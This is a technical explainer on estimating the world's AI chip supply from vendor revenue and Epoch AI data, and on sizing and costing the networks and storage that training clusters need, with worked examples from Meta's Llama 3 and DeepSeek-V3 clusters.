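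Epoch AI's model gave estimates of 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Blackwell estimate was 15% too low, which is more than rounding can explain. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assumed too high a price, assigned Blackwell too small a share of revenue, or missed sales of cheaper versions. It decided not to resolve the difference, which is reasonable for an estimate of world computing power but a problem for anyone who needs an accurate count of a single chip model.

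Epoch AI's Hopper count matches Huang's figure partly because Epoch AI adjusted its model in response to that figure, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent test would be. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the institute fixed a bug that had made its Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. The fix pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total back almost to where it had started.

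The prices Huang implied are uncertain too. He put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip. Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives about $126 billion, or $30,000 a chip for 4.2 million chips. Both totals can be true only if Huang rounded heavily or some of the $126 billion paid for servers and lower-end chips.

### Counting Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centers, so their chip output can't be estimated from sales to customers. For Google, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished TPUs and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom's AI chip business brought in $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Broadcom said 65% to 70% of its AI chip revenue came from custom processors and the rest from networking, so custom processors brought in $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other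 main customer for them, reported spending about $1 billion, so Google spent about $7 billion to $7.5 billion.

The price Google pays Broadcom for each chip isn't public. Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make by adding up the computing die, HBM, packaging and assembly, and then adds Broadcom's profit. It puts this cost at $4,600 to $5,500 for a TPU v7. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the selling price, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for 5,000 / 0.4 = $12,500. At a 50% margin it sells for $10,000, and at 65% for about $14,300. Broadcom's revenue is known, so the $10,000 price implies 43% more chips than the $14,300 price. Outside estimates of the v7's price also differ, with a research firm putting it at $8,000 and an analyst at $13,000.

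The mix of TPU models affects estimates of computing power even more than the margin does. Google switches production from one generation to the next almost at once, whereas Nvidia takes several quarters. When Epoch AI accounted for this in January 2026 and lowered its margin estimates, its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs rose by 36%, while its estimates of their number and total cost rose by only 5% and 3%.

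Google's recent growth also comes partly from better chips. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 totaled 2 million H100e, an average of 2.5 per chip. A v7 provides 2.3, so some of them must have been more powerful than the v7. Computing power doubled that quarter because there were about 1.65 times as many chips, each with about 1.2 times as much computing power on average.

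Indirect chip counts can be far off. Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, about 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed in February. Epoch AI had good evidence for about 1 million chips, from satellite images and Amazon's statements about two campuses built for Anthropic. To estimate the total, it divided that number by its guesses of the campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium supply and Anthropic's share of Amazon's total. The two campuses held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, a much bigger share than Epoch AI had assumed.

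AMD reports sales of its AI chips together with those of its ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI relies on AMD's statement that AI chips earned over $5 billion in 2024 and estimates the other quarters from executives' remarks. Epoch AI doesn't track chips designed by Microsoft, Meta, Intel or smaller companies such as Cerebras, and believes that together they make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

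### Price and performance across generations

The price of a flagship AI chip has risen with every generation, and so has its computing power per dollar. The last column of this table shows each chip's H100e rating divided by the midpoint of its price range.

| Chip | Volume sales began | Estimated price | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.32 | 27 |
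| Nvidia H100 | late 2022 | $22,000–30,000 (2025) | 1 | 38 |
| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 | 68 |
| Nvidia B300 | mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 | 2.5 | 58 |
| Google TPU v6e | late 2024 | $3,400–5,000 | 0.93 | 230 |
| Google TPU v7 | late 2025 | $9,800–14,700 | 2.3 | 190 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | late 2024 | about $4,000 | 0.67 | 170 |

Measured in H100e, the B300 seems a step backward from the B200, because H100e doesn't count its improvements in memory and 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's study of price and performance accounts for 4-bit arithmetic by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits it works on. On that measure, the B300 delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and the B200 delivers 1.8 times as much. A forecaster who applies a growth rate from that study to a stock of chips measured in 8-bit H100e mixes two units.

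The same study estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly bought H100s. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Blackwell. Because a trend measured over either period alone would be misleading, a forecast of the next two or three years should average over a whole chip generation, including the slow period.

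Google's and Amazon's chips look several times cheaper than Nvidia's mainly because their prices include less profit. Nvidia's margin is about 75% of its selling price, while Google pays the manufacturing cost plus Broadcom's smaller margin. If Google sold the TPU v6e, which costs about $1,750 to make, at a 75% margin, it would charge about $7,000. A buyer would then get about 130 H100e per million dollars, still twice what a B300 offers on paper. Custom chips also add more to world computing power than their share of spending suggests. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 made up 5% of spending on AI chips but, by the study's measure, 11% of the performance bought.

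### How fast supply has grown since 2022

Suppliers took about a year to respond to ChatGPT. Epoch AI's estimates add up to worldwide sales of about 91,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in the last quarter of 2022 and about 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, 5.9 times as many. Nvidia's H100 accounts for most of the increase. Its sales rose from 32,000 to 422,000 chips a quarter, while sales of the older A100 fell from 113,000 chips to 15,000.

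Better chips then replaced higher sales as the main source of growth in computing power. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the number of AI chips that Nvidia sold fell by about 15%, from 1.21 million to 1.03 million, while their combined computing power nearly doubled. The US government's ban on exporting the H20 to China caused part of the fall. Excluding the H20, the number of chips sold rose by 15%, still far less than the growth in computing power.

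Epoch AI published an estimate of 3.3 times a year in January 2026 and one of 2.5 times a year in October. Both can be right even if growth didn't slow during 2026, because only the January estimate includes the surge of 2023. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5 times averages (6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) = 3.35 times a year, close to the January estimate.

Missing data also inflated the January trend. The database covers Nvidia and Google before 2024 but adds AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the first quarter of that year. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal because those three companies made less than 10% of the chips at the time, but in its January table they account for about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Much of that was Trainium, whose figures Epoch AI later revised down, but some of the apparent growth between 2023 and 2024 comes from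 counting more companies.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of all Nvidia chips in existence had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. That estimate dates from before the database included other companies' chips, and its closeness to the October figure is a coincidence.

Growth may have slowed further during the period since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it wasn't statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by July 2026, the end of the last quarter Epoch AI could use. The October quarter offers a first test. At growth of 2.5 times a year, the 4 million H100e sold in the last quarter of 2025 would have risen to about 8 million three quarters later. Nvidia's 5.9 million and Google's 2 million total 7.9 million, before counting Amazon, AMD or the Chinese chipmakers, so there is no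 sign of a slowdown. With a 20% error in the Nvidia figure, though, this test can't distinguish growth of 2.5 times a year from 2.2 or 2.9.

Nvidia's forecast fits the same trend. The company expects revenue to grow about 75% in its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in early 2027. If performance per dollar keeps rising at 45% a year (49% after adjusting for inflation), the computing power Nvidia sells would increase by a factor of about 2.5 (1.75 × 1.45).

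### Why H100-equivalents understate capacity for running agents

H100e measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic, but a chip answering requests is often limited by how fast it can read data from memory. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second but read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, so it must do about 590 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Producing one token for one user takes only about two operations per parameter, or two per byte if each parameter takes up one byte. The chip must therefore serve hundreds of users together, reading each parameter once and using it for all of them.

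Agents make this sharing less effective. While a model works through a long task, the chip stores a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for everything the model has read so far. Each conversation has its own cache. SemiAnalysis found that long conversations fill up the HBM, so operators have to move caches to ordinary memory or flash storage and bring them back when the conversation continues. They also try to send each request to a machine that already holds the right cache. Faster arithmetic does little to help with storing or moving caches.

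Jason Li of Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to deal with the problem. It compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI combined the index with estimates of chip sales and estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Both figures count all chips sold to date and correspond to doubling times of 5.5 and 8.7 months.

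Most of the difference must come from the newest chips. If the world started the year with 100 units each of computing power and agent capacity, it ended with 260 units of computing power and 460 of agent capacity. The old chips still supplied 100 of each, so the new chips added 160 units of computing power and 360 of agent capacity. Each new H100e could therefore run about 2.25 times as many agents as an old one. This ratio will fall as chips like these become a larger part of the stock, and Epoch AI expects agent capacity to grow more slowly.

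Any such index depends on the workload it was designed for, so 4.6 is a poor estimate of the growth rate for training. H100e is still the better unit for that purpose, but it leaves out some things that buyers of training chips pay for, such as memory. Google's TPU v6e has twice the H100e rating of the older v5p and costs about a third less. Epoch AI nonetheless assumes that Google kept buying the v5p through most of 2025, because the v5p has much more memory.

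### How a revenue-based count goes wrong

**Estimates based on revenue can mistake price rises for extra chips.** Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honor existing orders, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia will revise its prices in fiscal 2028. Nvidia hasn't said by how much. If it charged 10% more for the same models, 75% more revenue would mean only 59% more chips (1.75 / 1.10 = 1.59). A forecaster who kept using last year's price would count the full 75% as extra chips. The H200 is an earlier example. It has more memory than the H100, and Epoch AI estimates that it could cost about $4,000 more, but it has the same H100e rating.

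**Quarters differ in length and don't match the calendar.** Nvidia's revenue rose 20% in the October quarter, from $96.2 billion in the quarter before. The company forecast a further 12% rise for the next quarter, to about $130 billion, but that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. Quarters that straddle the end of a year cause worse mistakes. Nvidia's third fiscal quarter ended on 26 October 2025, so Epoch AI's January 2026 table included less than a month of Nvidia sales for the last quarter of 2025. A reader who missed the "incomplete" label would have thought world sales fell by 60%. The missing sales also help explain why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e that month, while later estimates for the end of 2025 are about 20 million.

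**Revenue lags production because sellers book it after they make the chips.** Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over its days, which puts a new generation's chips too early in the quarter because their shipments start slowly and speed up. The error is small over a year but can be large for a single quarter, such as Rubin's first.

To estimate sales from factory output, analysts must subtract chips still in warehouses. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Nvidia and AMD report inventory only in dollars, so converting it to chips depends on estimates of manufacturing cost, which is how companies value inventory. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so $1 billion of finished B200s is about 156,000 chips. Dividing by the $37,000 selling price would give only 27,000. Much of the inventory is parts and half-finished chips, which makes the conversion harder.

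**Some of Nvidia's compute revenue doesn't come from selling chips.** Software and cloud services accounted for about $2 billion of its roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024. Nvidia's new agreements with neoclouds, worth $32 billion, also give it a share of what they earn above a guaranteed minimum from renting out its chips. If Nvidia books that income as compute revenue, the share that comes from new hardware will fall below the 95% to 99% that Epoch AI assumes.

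## Working out the network a cluster needs and what it costs

Real training runs get far less computing power from their chips than a count of H100e suggests, partly because of the network. Buyers are also spending more on networking equipment, which now brings in about a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue, up from a sixth a year ago.

### What the chips send one another

Engineers split a training run across chips in several ways, and each loads the network differently.

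Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups combine their gradients once per step, so the traffic comes in one large burst. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices in each layer across several chips, which need very fast links because they must exchange results in every layer. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips and passes results from one to the next. It sends little data, but some chips sit idle at each step while the pipeline fills and empties.

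Large runs combine all three ways of dividing the work. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, according to its 2024 paper. The eight chips in a server shared each layer, and 16 servers in a pipeline each held a different group of layers, so one copy of the model took 128 chips. Meta ran 128 copies side by side.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. This saves much arithmetic but adds traffic, because the experts are on different chips and every chip has to send tokens to many others at once, a pattern called all-to-all.

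### The all-reduce and the time it takes

In an all-reduce, every chip starts with its own gradients and ends with the sum of everyone's. The simplest efficient method arranges *N* chips in a ring, and each chip cuts its gradients (*S* bytes) into *N* pieces. In each round, every chip sends one piece to its neighbor and adds the piece it receives to its own. After *N* − 1 rounds, each chip holds the finished sum of one piece. Another *N* − 1 rounds pass the finished pieces around the ring. Each round moves *S*/*N* bytes over a link that carries *B* bytes a second, so:

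**time = 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *S*/*B***

Suppose each chip has 10 gigabytes of gradients and a network link of 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second. With 1,024 chips the all-reduce takes 2 × (1,023/1,024) × 10/50 = 0.40 seconds, and with eight chips it takes 0.35 seconds. The time hardly depends on the number of chips, which is why data parallelism scales so well. It depends almost entirely on how much each chip has to send and how fast its link is.

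The formula leaves out the small fixed delay in each round. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured delays of 3.7 microseconds between servers on different switches. These delays add a negligible 8 milliseconds in a ring of 1,024 chips, which has 2,046 rounds, but 0.12 seconds in a ring of 16,384 chips, which has 32,766 rounds. Engineers therefore avoid very long rings by combining gradients within each server or rack before combining them across the cluster.

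### How slow links leave chips idle

Suppose the chips in the example compute for 2 seconds in each step and then wait 0.4 seconds for the all-reduce, so they are idle 17% of the time. If the developer spreads the same batch over four times as many chips, each computes for only 0.5 seconds, but the all-reduce still takes 0.4 seconds. The chips are then idle 44% of the time, and the step finishes only 2.7 times as fast.

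Developers reduce the waiting by sending data while the chips compute. If the overlap were perfect, the chips would wait only when sending took longer than computing. DeepSeek overlapped the two and measured a training step of 19.9 seconds on 2,048 chips, of which about 2.1 seconds were still lost while the pipeline filled and emptied.

Each chip in that run averaged 432 trillion operations a second, which Zhao and colleagues report as 44% of its 16-bit peak. That is 22% of the 8-bit peak used to define H100e. Meta reported 38% to 43% of the 16-bit peak for the largest Llama 3 model, so the two companies reached similar shares of peak speed with quite different networks. At DeepSeek's rate, 100,000 H100s would need about 134 days for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 29 days at the 8-bit peak. The network causes only part of that gap, since chips also wait for data from their own memory.

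### Inside the rack

Nvidia's scale-up link is called NVLink. In an NVL72 rack, each of the 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, 18 times as much as a 400-gigabit network card can carry. The 10-gigabyte all-reduce that takes 0.4 seconds across the cluster takes 0.02 seconds inside the rack. Copper cables make this affordable, but at these speeds they work only over a couple of meters, so the links usually stay within one rack.

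Tensor parallelism and all-to-all traffic gain the most from a larger fast zone. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could answer a user if the network were the only limit. Each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each one to nine experts. Each token is about 7,000 numbers, sent at one byte each and returned at two, so each layer moves about 6 megabytes. A 400-gigabit card takes 121 microseconds to move that much data, and NVLink in an NVL72 takes 7. Over the model's 61 layers, the limit is 67 tokens a second per user with the card and about 1,200 with the rack. The rack figure is theoretical, but the gap also matters for training, because reinforcement learning spends most of its compute generating text.

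DeepSeek did not have such racks. It trained on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with less than half the NVLink speed. The links inside each server were only about four times as fast as the network outside, so DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. To suit the hardware, it also divided the model's experts among eight servers and let each token visit at most four of them. A server that receives a token passes it on to its own chips over NVLink, so the token crosses the slower network at most four times instead of eight. Handling the communication took up to 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip away from arithmetic.

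Rack names can mislead anyone counting chips. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia listed an "NVLink 144" switch among the parts of Rubin, counting each chip twice, as Huang did in his Blackwell total. The rack that shipped in 2026, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 chips, as many as a Blackwell rack.

### Between racks: InfiniBand and Ethernet

The two common types of scale-out network, InfiniBand and Ethernet, both use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read and write another server's memory without involving that server's main processor. InfiniBand was designed for supercomputers, and Nvidia is nearly its only supplier. Ethernet is the standard network in ordinary data centers, and many companies make equipment for it. RDMA on Ethernet is called RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet).

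Zhao and colleagues compared the two:

| | InfiniBand | Ethernet (RoCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, servers on the same switch | 2.8 microseconds | 3.6 microseconds |
| Delay, servers on different switches | 3.7 microseconds | 5.6 microseconds |
| Typical ports per switch | 64 | 128 |
| Price | significantly higher | lower |

The delay matters most for small, frequent messages. An extra 1.9 microseconds adds under 2% to the 121-microsecond exchange of tokens, and one such delay is negligible in an all-reduce that takes 0.4 seconds. DeepSeek still chose InfiniBand for its training network, and recommended it for training and inference where delay matters. On these numbers, a buyer who mostly runs large all-reduces would have little reason to pay extra for InfiniBand.

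### Counting switches and optical links

Most large clusters use a fat tree, a network in which every layer of switches has as much capacity as the layer below it, so all the chips can send at full speed at once. Each switch in the bottom layer uses half its ports for chips and half for links upward. If the switches have *k* ports and the tree has *L* layers, then:

- the largest possible cluster is 2 × (*k*/2)^*L* chips
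- a cluster of *H* chips needs (2*L* − 1) × *H*/*k* switches
- it needs *L* × *H* links, counting those from the chips to the first switch

A cluster of 16,384 chips connected by 64-port switches needs three layers of switches, because two layers can connect only 2 × 32² = 2,048 chips. The three layers use 5 × 16,384/64 = 1,280 switches and 3 × 16,384 = 49,152 links. An optical link needs a transceiver at each end. This is a small module that turns electrical signals into light and back. If every link is optical, the cluster needs 98,304 transceivers, or six per chip.

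| Chips | Ports per switch | Layers | Switches | Links | Transceivers if all optical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 64 | 2 | 96 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 3 | 1,280 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
| 65,536 | 64 | 3 | 5,120 | 196,608 | 393,216 |
| 100,000 | 64 | 4 | about 10,900 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| 100,000 | 128 | 3 | about 3,900 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

Between the first row and the fourth, the number of chips rises 49-fold, the links 98-fold and the switches 114-fold. Links and switches grow faster than chips because larger clusters need more layers of switches. Switches with more ports let a cluster grow further before it needs another layer. At 100,000 chips, moving from 64 ports to 128 removes a whole layer and nearly two-thirds of the switches, though the cost falls by a smaller proportion because each 128-port switch is more expensive. These counts assume one network port per chip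 and are a minimum for the site, since storage and management normally have their own networks.

### Meta's network for Llama 3

Few buyers pay for a full fat tree at the largest sizes. Meta built two clusters of about 24,000 H100s, one with InfiniBand and one with Ethernet, and trained its largest Llama 3 model on the Ethernet one. Each rack in that cluster held two servers, with 16 chips in total, and a switch. A second layer of switches joined 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 chips that could all communicate at full speed. A third layer joined eight pods into a cluster of 24,576 chips, but this layer had only a seventh of the capacity it would have in a full fat tree.

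A pod of 3,072 chips can send 154 terabytes a second in total, but only a seventh of that, 22 terabytes a second, can leave the pod. If every chip had to send data to another pod at once, each would get about 7 gigabytes a second instead of 50.

The traffic pattern of a training run makes this tolerable. A pod holds 24 of the 128-chip copies of the model. When the copies combine their gradients, the software can route each ring through all the copies in one pod before it goes on to the next pod. Each of the 128 rings then needs one link out of the pod, and together they need at most 128 × 50 gigabytes a second, or 6.4 terabytes a second, well within the 22 available. Meta's scheduler placed jobs according to the network's layout to keep traffic between pods low.

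The saving depends on the traffic. An all-to-all exchange spread evenly across pods would overwhelm the top layer, so a developer planning to train mixtures of experts must either keep each group of experts inside a pod or pay for more capacity. Cost estimates based only on the number of chips will miss this.

### DeepSeek's eight parallel networks

DeepSeek avoided the third layer by building eight separate networks, or planes. Each of its servers has eight chips and eight InfiniBand cards. The first card of every server connects to the first plane, the second card to the second plane, and so on. Each plane is a two-layer fat tree that can hold 2,048 cards, one from each of 2,048 servers, so the eight planes together support 16,384 chips.

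This design needs 8 × 96 = 768 switches, 40% fewer than the 1,280 in the single three-layer tree, and 32,768 links instead of 49,152. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it costs about $4,390 per chip, or $72 million in all. They estimate $7,500 per chip for a three-layer fat tree, which would come to $123 million for a cluster of this size. Their estimates follow a method from research on another network design, so they are better for comparing designs than for predicting what a buyer would pay.

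Data for a chip on another plane must first cross NVLink, or the slower links inside the server, to reach the right card. This adds some delay, which hurts inference more than training. In return, congestion on one plane can't spread to the others.

DeepSeek reconfigured its cluster to compare the design with an ordinary single network. A training step took 19.93 seconds with eight planes and 19.95 seconds with the single network, a difference within measurement error. The test covered only 2,048 chips because export restrictions kept DeepSeek from getting many more, and a single two-layer tree would also have been enough at that size. The test showed that splitting the network did not slow training, but the saving at 16,384 chips is still a calculation.

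### Congestion

A network with enough total capacity can still be slow. Ordinary Ethernet assigns each stream of data to one of the available paths by a fixed rule, which works well when thousands of small streams average out, but training produces a few huge ones. If 32 chips under one switch each send a stream upward, and the switch spreads the streams at random over 32 links, on average 12 links will carry nothing and the busiest will usually carry three or four streams. The chips sharing that link send data at a third or a quarter of their normal speed, and the rest of the cluster waits for them.

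DeepSeek tested the default routing rule on Ethernet and found severe losses. Adaptive routing, in which switches spread packets over many paths according to how busy each path is, did much better, but it needs network cards that can reorder packets that arrive by different routes. Meta used a simpler fix. It split the traffic between each pair of chips into 16 streams to even out the load, and bought switches with large buffers to absorb bursts. It could then run its 24,000-chip Ethernet cluster without the usual congestion controls.

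In all-to-all traffic, many chips may send to the same one at once and fill its link. The resulting queue can delay unrelated traffic, such as an all-reduce. Zhao and colleagues recommend that Ethernet switches give each connection its own queue, because current switches have too few queues to separate the kinds of traffic.

### Failed links

Larger clusters have more links that can break. If, for illustration, each link fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips with one link from each chip to its first switch would lose about 55 of those links a day, or one every 26 minutes. Traffic can go around a broken link higher in the tree. But a chip with only one network port is cut off when its link breaks, and the job may stop until engineers replace the part or restart without that server.

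Zhao and colleagues also describe links that drop out briefly and come back, which can slow a job, or crash it if the software times out too soon. They want network cards with several ports, each connected to a different plane, so that a chip could lose one port and keep running more slowly. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card, a generation newer than the ones DeepSeek used, supports four planes. Buyers of large clusters should also budget for spare transceivers and cables, and for people to replace them.

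### Optics built into the switch

In most clusters the transceivers plug into the front of the switch, so electrical signals have to travel there from the switch chip. At today's speeds the transceiver uses a lot of power to clean up those signals. Co-packaged optics move the optical parts next to the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path to a few centimeters or less.

The three-layer network for 100,000 chips in the table has 600,000 transceivers, about 500,000 of them in switches. At an assumed 10 watts each, the transceivers in switches use 5 megawatts, which adds 4% to the roughly 128 megawatts that a site with 100,000 H100s needs for its servers. If co-packaged optics cut the 5 megawatts to a third, they would free enough power for another 2,600 H100s. Buyers who can't get more power will pay for even this small gain in computing power. Repairs are harder, though, because a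 technician can swap a plug-in transceiver in minutes, while a fault in optics built into a switch may take the whole switch out of service.

This technology is now in commercial products. Nvidia (2026) said in August that its Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches, which come with either plug-in or co-packaged optics, were arriving at the largest AI sites. It didn't say how many buyers chose each kind.

### What buyers spend on networks

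Nvidia's networking revenue is the best public measure of how spending has responded:

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's data center revenue | Networking | Networking's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $8.2 billion | 16% |
| April 2026 | about $75 billion | $14.8 billion | 20% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | about $17.5 billion | 20% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | about $21 billion if the share held | – |

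Constellation Research reported the first row's figures. Nvidia said on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that networking had grown 18% in a quarter, which gives the July figure. Networking revenue more than doubled between October 2025 and July 2026, while compute revenue rose by about two-thirds. Nvidia counts NVLink switches as networking, so the spread of NVL72 racks, which contain many of them, explains part of the increase.

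If networking kept its 20% share in the October 2026 quarter, compute made up 80% of data center revenue instead of the 82% assumed in the estimate of 5.9 million H100e. That would lower the estimate by about 2%, which is much smaller than its other errors.

Nvidia's sales cover only part of the market. Broadcom makes the switch chips in much of the Ethernet equipment other companies sell, and its AI networking revenue was roughly $4 billion in fiscal 2024. Arista builds complete switches, largely around Broadcom's chips, so adding the two companies' revenues would count many chips twice. Arista sells to hyperscalers, including Meta, which used its switches in the Llama 3 cluster. Cisco, the traditional leader in corporate networks, sells Ethernet switches for AI clusters with chips of its own design.

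Nvidia also sells Ethernet equipment for AI, and revenue from that line, Spectrum-X, grew 2.6-fold in the year to July 2026. Nvidia said this was helping it become the world's largest network company. Buyers moving toward Ethernet are therefore not necessarily moving away from Nvidia.

### The network's share of a cluster's cost

How much the network adds to the cost depends on what counts as the cluster. DeepSeek estimates that the scale-out network alone costs $4,390 per chip with two layers and $7,500 with three, which adds 17% and 29% to the price of an H100 at about $26,000. Networking, including NVLink, makes up about 20% of Nvidia's equipment revenue.

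Networking is a smaller share of a whole site's cost, which also includes buildings, power and cooling. Colossus 2 should cost about $32,000 per H100e, or $80,000 per B300. If Nvidia's 20-to-80 split between networking and compute applies, a $43,000 chip needs about $10,600 of networking, which is 13% of $80,000. A forecaster with no better data could estimate networking at 20% of spending on Nvidia equipment, or 10% to 15% of a site's total cost.

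A faster network is worth buying if it raises the cluster's output by a larger percentage than it raises the cluster's cost. Suppose a cluster costs $40,000 per chip, including $4,400 for the network, and doubling the speed of the links doubles the network's cost. The total rises by 11%. In the run that computes for 2 seconds and spends 0.4 seconds on the all-reduce, a step would take 2.2 seconds instead of 2.4, so the cluster would do 9% more work and the upgrade wouldn't quite be worth the money. In the run spread over four times as many chips, a step would take 0.7 seconds instead of 0.9, so the cluster would do 29% more work and the upgrade would easily be worth it.

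### One supplier's system or open Ethernet

Nvidia's argument for selling everything together is that it designs the chips, NVLink, switches, cards and software to fit one another. On the August call it said that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra, but this is a vendor's figure for the whole system, so it can't be used to judge the network. Faster deployment is a better argument. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia said hyperscalers got Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation. A cluster of 100,000 H100s rented at $2 an hour each earns $144 million a month. If engineers from several suppliers took a month to trace a fault, the lost rent would be about a fifth of the cost of a three-layer network at DeepSeek's estimate.

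Google and Microsoft both design their own AI chips but already run Nvidia's Rubin racks, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). In a shortage, though, companies buy whatever they can get, so their orders are weak evidence for the merits of buying the whole package from a single supplier.

The package also costs more in total. Nvidia says its potential revenue per gigawatt of data center has grown from $18 billion with the H100 generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. The Rubin figure assumes that the customer also buys main processors, networks and a separate inference chip from Nvidia.

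Open Ethernet lets a buyer make suppliers compete and use the same network for Nvidia chips, TPUs and others. Llama 3 is the strongest evidence that it works, since Meta trained one of the largest models of 2024 on it. But Meta employs many network engineers who could tune it, and a neocloud with a few dozen staff may not get the same result. Buyers have less choice inside the rack, where NVLink is Nvidia's own design and the open alternative, UALink, can't simply replace it for a customer who has bought Nvidia's chips. In scale-out networks, the evidence favors Ethernet for large buyers with their own specialists, while smaller buyers have good reasons to pay for the complete system.

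### Common mistakes in sizing networks

- Confusing bits with bytes. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 gigabytes a second, and someone who puts 400 into the all-reduce formula gets a time eight times too short.
- Mixing one-way and two-way speeds. Suppliers often quote NVLink's speed as the sum of both directions, 1,800 gigabytes a second for an NVL72 chip. The all-reduce formula needs the one-way speed, 900.
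- Using the rated speed. DeepSeek's cards managed a little over 40 gigabytes a second out of a rated 50. At 40, the 0.40-second all-reduce takes 0.50.
- Leaving out the links to the chips. Zhao and colleagues list 2,048 links for a two-layer network of 2,048 chips, which counts only those between switches. The chips need another 2,048.
- Scaling up the cost per chip from a small cluster. A price for 2,048 chips leaves out the extra layers that a cluster of 100,000 may need.

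## Working out the storage a cluster needs and what it costs

A training run sends far less data to storage than between chips, but it uses storage for more purposes. Storage holds the raw and cleaned data, supplies batches fast enough to keep the chips busy, saves checkpoints, and keeps the logs that engineers search when something goes wrong. Inference systems have recently begun using storage to hold the working memory of conversations when it no longer fits beside the chips.

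### Feeding the chips

Training text takes up little storage. Each step of Meta's largest Llama 3 run processed about 16 million tokens, or 64 megabytes if the software stores each token as a four-byte number. A step took about six seconds, based on the speed Meta reported and the rule of six operations per parameter per token. All 16,384 chips together therefore read about 11 megabytes a second, which a laptop's flash drive could supply. Meta's scaling experiments suggested training a model of about the size of that Llama 3 model on 16.55 trillion tokens, which would take up 66 terabytes and fit on three large drives.

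The storage for the training run was 3,600 times bigger than the final text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 240 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) on 7,500 servers with flash drives, which could sustain 2 terabytes a second and peak at 7. The paper doesn't break down what was stored, but raw web pages, discarded versions of the data set and old checkpoints can each take more room than the final text.

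Images and video need faster storage than text, and more of it. If, for illustration, each chip read 100 megabytes of video a second, 16,384 chips would need 1.6 terabytes a second, most of what Meta's system could sustain. A buyer therefore needs to know what kind of data the model will train on before sizing the storage.

The loading software reads batches ahead into a buffer so that a slow drive doesn't stall the chips, and it has to refill that buffer after a restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's largest runs, reports that the first step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Refilling the buffer was one of several causes.

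### The size of a checkpoint

**checkpoint size = parameters × bytes per parameter**

A checkpoint must include the optimizer state as well as the parameters. Adam, the usual method for adjusting parameters, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. At four bytes each, the parameter and its two averages take 12 bytes, so a checkpoint takes 4.9 terabytes for a 405-billion-parameter model and 12 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. A finished copy of the 405-billion-parameter model for answering users, at two bytes per parameter, would take 0.8 terabytes.

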